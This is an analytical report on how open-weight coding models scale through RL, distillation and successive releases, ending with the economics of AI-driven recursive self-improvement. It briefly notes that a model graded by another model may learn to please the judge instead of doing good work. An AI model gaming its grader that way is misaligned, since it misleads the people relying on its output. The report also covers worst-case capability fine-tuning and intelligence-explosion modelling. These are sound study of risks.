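Cursor made that choice in 2026. When it released Composer 2.5 in May, it announced that it and SpaceXAI were training "a significantly larger model from scratch, using 10x more total compute". If Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, as estimated earlier, the new model would take about 3.9 × 10^26, slightly less than Grok 4. All of Colossus 2 could do that in about ten days. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had already said that Composer 2 was probably smaller than closed models of similar ability, which hints at why Cursor might want more parameters.

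At a later company event, a co-founder said the model was about as large as Opus and GPT, would use ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models, and would be ready within weeks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

On 8 July 2026, SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5. It is almost certainly the announced model or a close relative, but Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* doesn't confirm this or give a compute figure. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reported that training used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. According to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, Elon Musk said the model was built on xAI's V9 foundation model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. This total is only about 45% larger than Kimi K2.5's, though the number of active parameters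 could differ by more.

In a post quoted by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper. The scores collected in *Model Drop*, by the newsletter handyai, are mixed. Grok 4.5 got 83.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the best models, but 64.7% on the harder bug fixes of SWE-Bench Pro, where Anthropic's Fable 5 got 80.4%. On DeepSWE, another software engineering test, it scored 17 points below Fable 5. CursorBench would have been the most useful comparison with Composer 2.5, but Cursor had accidentally included an old copy of its own code in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on that test.

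The move to a larger model produced a strong general model that was near the frontier on some tests and well behind it on others. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from size, from compute or from the trillions of tokens of Cursor's usage data.

SpaceXAI and Cursor have since trained Grok 4.7 on an even larger base than Grok 4.6's and given it a longer RL run, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*.

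| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 37.6% | 57.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Electrical engineering (EEBench) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 56.4% |
| Clinical reasoning (HealthBench Professional) | 48.5% | 56.7% | 62.1% |

Effort settings may explain part of the difference, since Cursor mostly ran Grok 4.7 at "extra high" and Grok 4.6 at "high". Still, the gains are large and extend well beyond programming.

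Cursor said in July that it would keep offering the smaller Composer 2.5 and release new models in the same class, which are cheaper to run. The Cursor app has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### The S-curve in reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a comparable formula for RL. Most of their experiments used a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 maths problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training and regularly measured the model's pass rate on those, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

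R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. R_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, s was about 2 for the team's best recipe. With that value, a run makes 90% of the possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times, so another tenfold increase in compute can add at most the remaining 1%.

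The study used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. The method also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, when predicting from 16,000 hours to 45,000. This is good evidence that a trainer can tell early whether a run is worth continuing.

The ceiling differed between recipes. It was 0.61 for the team's own, which they call ScaleRL, and lower for the recipes of DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of 0.02. Some changes raised the ceiling:

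- Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe.
- Larger batches and longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) made progress slower at first but led to a higher pass rate in the end.
- Llama 4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the small model and overtook it with one-sixth of the RL compute.

Many other debated settings mostly changed how quickly the model reached its performance ceiling. Some training recipes that looked better with a small amount of compute were worse with a large amount.

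R_max therefore depends on the model, the training recipe and the set of problems. Khatri and colleagues also trained on the same problems repeatedly, while Cursor never repeats a task and adds harder ones as the model improves. In effect, Cursor keeps moving to a new curve before the old one flattens, and it can do so as long as it finds suitable tasks.

The study also used far less compute than companies now use. Its 100,000-GPU-hour run took at most about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, counting one GB200 as about 2.5 H100s and assuming 40% utilisation. Cursor's added training for Composer 2.5 took roughly ninety times as much, on the earlier estimate.

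Composer's scores don't show a ceiling yet. On Terminal-Bench, the fourfold increase in total compute from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 added 11 to 14 points, or 5 to 7 per doubling. The next increase, about 1.7-fold to Composer 2.5, added 7.6 points, or 10 per doubling. Compute may not explain all of the larger gain per doubling, because Cursor also improved its methods and made far more tasks. The scores show only that further training could still improve Kimi K2.5 after Composer 2.

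Results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cast some doubt on the ceiling. The team fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the same RL runs. Over the first 200 training steps, both fitted almost perfectly. When the team continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code flattened out as the S-curve predicts.

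Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that this happens because, over a short stretch, both formulas approximate the same underlying process well. So a trainer can use an early fit to predict the next doubling, but not to locate a distant ceiling or rule one out. Forecasts of the next doubling held up well for maths, the training subject, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had no reason to notice this difference, because they fitted their curves to problems from the same set as the training data.

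### Whether RL adds abilities

A rising pass rate could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves more reliably what it could already solve with luck. To tell these apart, researchers let the model try each problem many times. Best-of-K, also called pass@K, counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of that is

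1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. Its average success rate is 15.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. After RL, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen to 45%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

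In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the RL-trained models they tested beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had many. They concluded that RL had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. If that is generally true, the base model's pretraining firmly limits what RL can add.

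In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, much longer than was usual. The trained model beat its base model even when both had many attempts at each problem, and it solved some kinds of problem that the base model had failed every time.

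Cursor's evidence supports Liu and colleagues. During Composer 2's RL run, the average and best-of-K scores rose together, both on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* takes this to mean that RL did more than shift the model towards solutions it already had.

But that doesn't follow. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model that picks a strategy and then carries it out, RL can raise or lower best-of-K just by changing how often the model picks each existing strategy. The result depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in K attempts. Best-of-K rises if RL makes the rare good strategies for those problems more common, and falls if it makes them rarer. Also, the losses that Yue and colleagues describe appear mostly at high K, and Cursor is unlikely to have repeated long coding sessions hundreds of times each.

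Cheng and colleagues found that added training sometimes raised a model's best-of-1,024 score and sometimes lowered it. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 maths problems. The most common result, especially in maths, was a higher average score but a lower best-of-1,024. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the Qwen model rarely solved, both scores rose, the average from 3.8% to 9.9% and best-of-1,024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, best-of-1,024 rose or fell depending on whether the training had included code.

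They also had a language model sort the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. Before RL, the Qwen model used an average of 3.2 different strategies per question in up to 16 attempts, and afterwards 2.7. Yet about one in eight of its solutions after RL used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the attempts after RL used binary search, which is faster. The base model could surely write a binary search and might have used one in a seventeenth attempt, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

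The difference matters less to people who use a model than the dispute suggests. Nobody can rely on a model for a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts, so RL that raises the rate to one in two gives users something new. RL fails when the success rate is practically zero, because the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. Trainers can often get around this by starting with easier versions of the task, so that the model learns to solve harder ones step by step. Nobody has shown how far this can go without more pretraining.

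### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers tested how dangerous others could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with other open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

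In both areas, the trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level. Compared with other open models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology and didn't substantially advance what was already possible. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's researchers knew gpt-oss better than any outsider and had the methods of a frontier laboratory, and they still couldn't train it to the level of their best closed model. That is evidence of a real limit. But gpt-oss is small, with about 5 billion active parameters in its larger version, and the test covers only the methods and effort of mid-2025. A year later, Composer 2.5 came close to the leading closed models in its field. It was built from a base with six times as many active parameters and used far more added compute than is usual. A worst-case test like OpenAI's can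 therefore go out of date while the weights stay public.

### Data, graders and breadth

**Text.** The table for Apertus assumed an unlimited supply of new text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and that the benefit then fades. Four passes over all the public text would be 1,200 trillion tokens, so the table's row with 1,500 trillion is already slightly out of reach. A specialist model runs out of text sooner, since code or medicine is only a fraction of the total. Private data can help, and Cursor collects a great deal of it from its users, but someone who only downloads a model has no such data.

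RL works best where a program can check the answer, as in maths and much of programming. A business plan or a legal argument needs a person or another model to judge it, and the trained model may learn to please the judge instead of doing good work. Even in programming, problems become less useful once the model can reliably solve them. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts. For Grok 4.5, Cursor needed problems that even frontier models fail at. Its engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the rest of the training environment. By Cursor's account, some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

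Harder tasks also take longer, so each graded attempt uses more compute. At eight operations per active parameter per token, 10^25 FLOP is enough for a model like Kimi K2.5 to make about 390 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, but fewer than 8 million attempts of 5 million tokens each. Each longer attempt still produces only one score unless the trainer finds ways to grade the intermediate steps.

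**Breadth.** Improvement in one subject may not carry over to others. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, RL on the same maths problems reliably improved the Qwen and Gemma models at maths, but in other subjects one model often improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems helped the Qwen model with code but not with everything else. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions harmed performance in other subjects more than RL did, and the Gemma model got worse in every other subject tested.

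The same thing happens on a smaller scale within programming. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked lower on several independent tests than on Cursor's own. Training on a broader mix of tasks helps, and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on science problems, research papers and office work. Even so, when testers asked Grok 4.5 questions that have no answer, it made one up 54% of the time, according to handyai. A trainer who wants a model to improve at everything has to find tasks and graders for each skill, including admitting that it doesn't know.

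## Successive public releases and learning from stronger models

A model's size limits what further training can achieve, but developers can switch to a newer model. When one developer publishes a model's weights, others can build on them, and the next release gives them all a new starting point. Capability can keep rising this way only if somebody keeps training new models and releasing their weights for free.

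### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot AI has released four main versions of its Kimi model in about a year, including the one Cursor used. The technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) confirm the token counts used earlier for those two models. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* states that K2.5 started from the base version of K2, which supports the larger of the two compute estimates for K2.5.

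| Release | Date | Starting point | Pretraining in this step | Total pretraining compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | From scratch | 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | K2's base weights | About 15 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Probably K2.5 | Unknown | At least 5.9 × 10^24, if it started from K2.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Almost certainly from scratch | 15 to 30 trillion tokens (assumed) | 0.9 to 1.9 × 10^25 |

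*Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI's model card, states that K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5 but doesn't specify which weights the training started from. The scores suggest that Moonshot started from K2.5's weights and mostly added RL. The score on MCPMark, a test of tool use, rose from 29.5 to 55.9, and the score on Terminal-Bench rose from 50.8 to 66.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose only from 87.6 to 90.5. One would expect large gains on agent tasks and small gains in knowledge if Moonshot did little new pretraining, but these results don't prove that it did.

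According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, with 93 layers instead of K2.5's 61 and 896 experts instead of 384. Most layers also use a new kind of attention. The earlier weights don't fit this design, so Moonshot almost certainly trained K3 from scratch. The card doesn't give a token count, so the range in the table assumes that K3 was trained on between half as much text as K2.5 and the same amount.

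Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as K2's did. If so, K3's pretraining was equivalent to between 2.3 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP at K2's efficiency, a range that includes the 3.9 × 10^25 estimated for Composer 2.5. Much of Cursor's compute went into RL on programming, so the two models' training isn't interchangeable, but anyone who downloads K3 gets a comparable amount of training for free.

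K3 costs more to improve, however. Each token of further training takes more than three times as many operations as it does for K2.5, so another 15 trillion tokens would cost about $20 million instead of $6 million. Adding three times the base compute, as Cursor did for Composer 2, would cost between $60 million and $120 million, compared with an estimated $37 million for Composer 2. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights fill 18 H100s, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators just to run the model.

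### Where the relay breaks

Moonshot and Cursor both trained K2.5 further in the spring of 2026. Their results alternated at the top on two public tests:

| Released | Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Kimi K2.5 | Public | 50.8 | 73.0 |
| 19 March | Composer 2 | Closed | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | Public | 66.7 | 76.7 |
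| 18 May | Composer 2.5 | Closed | 69.3 | 79.8 |

The companies used different software for some of the tests, so differences of two or three points mean little. Still, a free general-purpose model matched or passed Composer 2 on both tests within about a month, despite the compute Cursor had added. Cursor then regained the lead, again starting from K2.5 rather than K2.6.

Cursor kept its weights closed, so neither Moonshot nor anyone else could build on its added training. Composer 2.5 didn't include Moonshot's work on K2.6 either, so each company paid separately to improve the same model. To move to K3, Cursor would have to repeat its training on the new weights, though it could reuse its tasks, test environments and data. Some outside developers do share their work, as Prime Intellect did by publishing the weights of INTELLECT-3.

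K3's licence, reproduced on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, doesn't require a company to publish a derived model. A business that offers customers access to the model itself needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in twelve months. A product with the model built in, like Cursor's code editor, doesn't need that agreement. It has to display the name "Kimi K3" once it earns over $20 million a month or has more than 100 million monthly users, unless the company gets the model through one of Moonshot's certified partners.

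A developer can also release less than others need for further training. The South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot released both base and chat versions of K2 and recommended the base for people who wanted full control over further training. For K2.5, *Kimi K2.5* mentions only the release of post-trained checkpoints. Without a K2.5 base, someone who wants to do more pretraining must either start from weights that RL has already altered or go back to K2's base and lose 15 trillion tokens of training.

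Methods pass between companies more easily than improved weights do, because a published method can be used in a new network of any size. The K2 models use a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek introduced, and K3's expert layers also build on DeepSeek's, according to a summary of the technical report *Kimi K3*.

### Distillation from closed models

Companies can also learn from models they can't download. In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. A trainer who has the teacher's weights can use its probabilities for every possible next token:

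L = −(1/T) × Σ_t Σ_v q_t(v) × log p_t(v)

Here q_t(v) is the probability the teacher gives to token v at position t, and p_t(v) is the student's. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 1, this becomes the ordinary pretraining loss. Moonshot used a related method when training K3. It trained separate specialist models with RL, then taught a single model to imitate them on attempts that the single model had generated.

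A closed teacher model usually returns only text, so the student model has to learn from finished answers. These can show the student how to divide up a problem, which tool to call and how to recover from an error. They don't contain knowledge the teacher didn't use, and many developers also hide the teacher's full reasoning. The student therefore still has to start from a good base model.

Distillation saves most compute where RL is least efficient. Suppose a model the size of K2.5 solves a hard task once in 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each. Finding one success takes, on average,

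2 × 32 × 10^9 × 10^5 × 1,000 ≈ 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP

Training on a teacher's correct solution of the same length takes

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 10^5 ≈ 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP

or about one 330th as much. A set of 100,000 such solutions contains 10 billion tokens. Training on all of them would take 0.03% of K2.5's pretraining compute and cost about $4,000. Buying them would cost more: $150,000 for the output alone at the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for K3, and probably more from a leading American developer.

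In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared large-scale RL with fine-tuning on examples prepared with R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on a maths competition after RL. The same base model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on about 800,000 of these examples, while R1 itself scored 79.8%.

A student model trained to imitate a teacher usually doesn't surpass it, because the loss is lowest when the student answers exactly as the teacher would. The student copies the teacher's mistakes and has no way to discover better answers through imitation. A trainer can partly overcome this by discarding wrong solutions or combining several teachers. Distillation can also raise the success rate on a hard task from almost zero to a level at which RL works, and RL can then take the student past the teacher. After that, though, the student's developer has to spend its own compute to discover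 better answers.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In 2025 a US House committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, including 3.4 million to Moonshot. If an exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, Moonshot's would total 17 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of the text in K2.5's pretraining. That would be far too little to replace pretraining, but enough for a large set of post-training examples.

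In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", according to a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. Two House committees opened an investigation the same month. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reported that in their announcement, the committees acknowledged that distillation can be legitimate but objected to fraudulent accounts, proxy networks and breaches of the seller's terms.

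On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced K3, Kratsios made a more specific accusation. According to a House Committee on Homeland Security release, he said that Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for large-scale distillation of American models and trained on advanced systems it wasn't authorised to obtain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of such theft. Reuters has reported that the FBI accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

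By late November the US government had not punished any Chinese AI company over this. Asked by Reuters about a planned disclosure rule, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology and will protect its companies' rights. It did not address distillation. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Some distillation probably took place, since it is cheap and the incentive is strong. It is much harder to say how much of K3's ability came from it. Account records can show that a company collected outputs, but not how much better its model became by training on them. The accusers also have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with these companies and American officials want customers to avoid Chinese models.

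### What the open-weight lag implies

The open-weight lag is the time by which the best open model trails the best closed one. Epoch AI puts it at about four months in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models on cyber tasks. Alexander estimated six months and wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the lag had been stable for several years.

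These figures compare models as their developers released them. Closed developers are testing stronger models that the public hasn't seen, so the real gap is longer. Companies can shorten the gap in one field by training an open model further, as Cursor did for programming.

A stable lag could mean that open developers depend on the closed ones, for example by distilling each new model as it appears. Closed models would then limit how good open models could get. If closed models stopped improving, open models would come close to them within months and then slow down. But the same lag could arise if open developers made their own progress with less compute. In that case, open models would catch up with the stalled closed models and overtake them. As long as closed models keep improving, we can't distinguish between these explanations from the lag alone.

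K3's results are some evidence against a strict ceiling. By Moonshot's figures, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on three of nine coding tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on seven. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, and in one of K3's three wins over Fable 5, safety measures interrupted Fable 5 on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot also says K3 is weaker than both models overall. K3 ranked fourth worldwide on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

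A company that imitated a single teacher would be unlikely to produce this mixture of wins and losses. K3 also has an architecture and training methods that Moonshot couldn't have copied from a chat interface. Moonshot therefore seems to depend only partly on closed frontier models. Chinese laboratories have fewer chips, which could account for much of the remaining lag. Someone who waits to download the next release can expect to stay some months behind, and anyone who wants to get ahead has to pay for training that nobody has published.

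### Whether the releases will continue

Publishing weights is partly a way to win customers. Moonshot sells access to K3, and its licence lets it negotiate with larger companies that want to sell access themselves. Moonshot also says it wants to spread the technology and promote research. The Beijing Municipal Government has given it some encouragement by publicising K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

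These reasons could weaken as models become more expensive. At the rental price used earlier, K3's pretraining would have cost between $20 million and $40 million, up to three times as much as K2.5's. A developer that spends ten times more on its next model may prefer to keep it private. K3's licence may be a step in that direction. K2.6 came with a lightly modified version of the permissive MIT licence, while K3 has its own licence, which includes the rule for companies that sell access.

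Many American companies want open releases to continue. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others signed a letter in support of open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to them, so these three companies also have commercial reasons to support open releases. Anthropic didn't sign, and said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander expects governments to tolerate open-weight models until criminals use one to cause serious harm, and then to ban them quickly.

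For now, the US government treats American open models leniently. On 4 August the White House showed leading companies a framework for testing models before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The framework asks developers to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, but officials may review them later if those models make a breakthrough. The exemption makes some sense while open models trail the frontier.

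Chinese open models face more resistance. On 20 November the two House committees published their investigation's findings and twelve recommendations. The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The Treasury and the White House have also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources described this as a way to discourage their use without a ban, and it was unclear how much support the plan had.

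Neither proposal would stop anyone from downloading weights, but both might change which models American companies build on. Cursor told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor can do this more easily than most companies because it now has SpaceXAI's models and data centres.

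Other companies have less choice. Uren (2026), in an article on the committees' report, writes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and that American open models from companies such as Meta and Nvidia aren't as good. OpenRouter is a service that passes queries to many models. In August, 60% of its American requests, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most, but its records also exclude companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

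The committees therefore also propose a national programme for American open-weight models, with public compute and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. As Uren points out, that would amount to a framework for domestic distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic would probably oppose. The programme would also make the relay less dependent on a few Chinese companies.

If all new releases stopped, the weights already published would remain in circulation. K3 would be one of the last public starting points, and anyone who wanted a larger model would have to enlarge it or pay to pretrain a new one.

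## Whether AI research by the models themselves removes the limits

The owner of a downloaded model can also use it to do AI research. The model looks for better training methods, the owner uses them to train a better model, and the better model continues the research. Each round can raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same chips achieve more. If the gains are large enough, they could even loosen the limit set by model size, by making it feasible to pretrain a larger model on a modest cluster.

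In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that this doesn't follow if each discovery makes the next one harder. Progress could then slow every year even if machines did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when "self-sustaining acceleration" occurs, in which capability grows faster and faster without any more chips or people.

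### Growth on a fixed number of chips

Economists describe research of many kinds with the formula

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

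Suppose AI models do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Suppose also that every doubling of A doubles R, because the same chips then do twice as much research. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns parameter

r = λ/β

If λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

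| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 4.8 months | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |

At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before. The improved models work only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much research, but the models also work twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time and progress stays exponential. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research, so it takes about a fifth less time than the one before.

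If r stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take only 4.8 years in total, and efficiency would become infinite. That can't happen, so r has to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce a temporary growth spurt. If software already uses half of a chip's peak speed, for example, no improvement can more than double its efficiency. Similarly, if training has two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half.

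### Researchers and experiments

AI research also needs experiments. A model can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work requires training models with them, and that takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling AI labour may therefore produce much less than double the research effort.

How much less depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, economists call the two inputs substitutes, and when it is below 1, complements. With equal weights for compute K and labour L, research effort is

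R = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

or the square root of K × L if σ is exactly 1. The next table keeps compute fixed and adds labour.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

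Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources from 2014 to 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices and got σ = 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace compute quite easily. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a firm could run at nearly the size of its largest model, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their formula, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

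The two estimates differ because compute became cheaper while frontier models became more expensive to train. The price of a FLOP fell a lot relative to wages, and the firms bought so much more compute per employee that wages became a smaller share of their spending. Firms would do that if compute could replace people. But the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages, and the firms still spent a growing share on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without such experiments.

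The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. Under this assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for that reason. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments in 2024 as for final training runs. An error in the ratio matters little if it is off by the same factor every year, but nobody outside the firms knows whether it was.

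The loop depends heavily on the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed compute requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible. Even at σ = 1, the loop is much weaker than the simple formula suggests. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used rough figures for laboratories in which research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute has a weight of two-thirds in research, r is about 1 when both inputs grow. When only labour grows, r is a third of that, about 0.3, and progress slows even faster than in the first row of the growth table. Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments to test such assumptions, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

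In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that the loop could accelerate anyway. He treats the ceiling in the formula as a maximum speed for software progress and considers how high it might be. One of his examples corresponds to σ = 0.83, which with equal weights gives a ceiling of 32 times the starting speed. Progress could therefore speed up a lot before the lack of compute stopped the acceleration.

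One argument for a high ceiling is historical. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by several orders of magnitude, and if σ were far below 1, the scarcer input should have nearly halted research. The argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of frontier-sized experiments, which has probably changed much less.

Better researchers might also need fewer large experiments, because they could choose more carefully what to test or learn from small models what will work in big ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this doesn't help the loop as long as the factor of a thousand stays constant. The bottleneck loosens only if AI models keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments, and there is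 little evidence yet on whether they will.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their test for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (gain in ECI points from efficiency) > 1

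The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so it equals 1. For the third, they use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, which gives 6.5, or about 4.5 points for every doubling of efficiency. So 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, which means each point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

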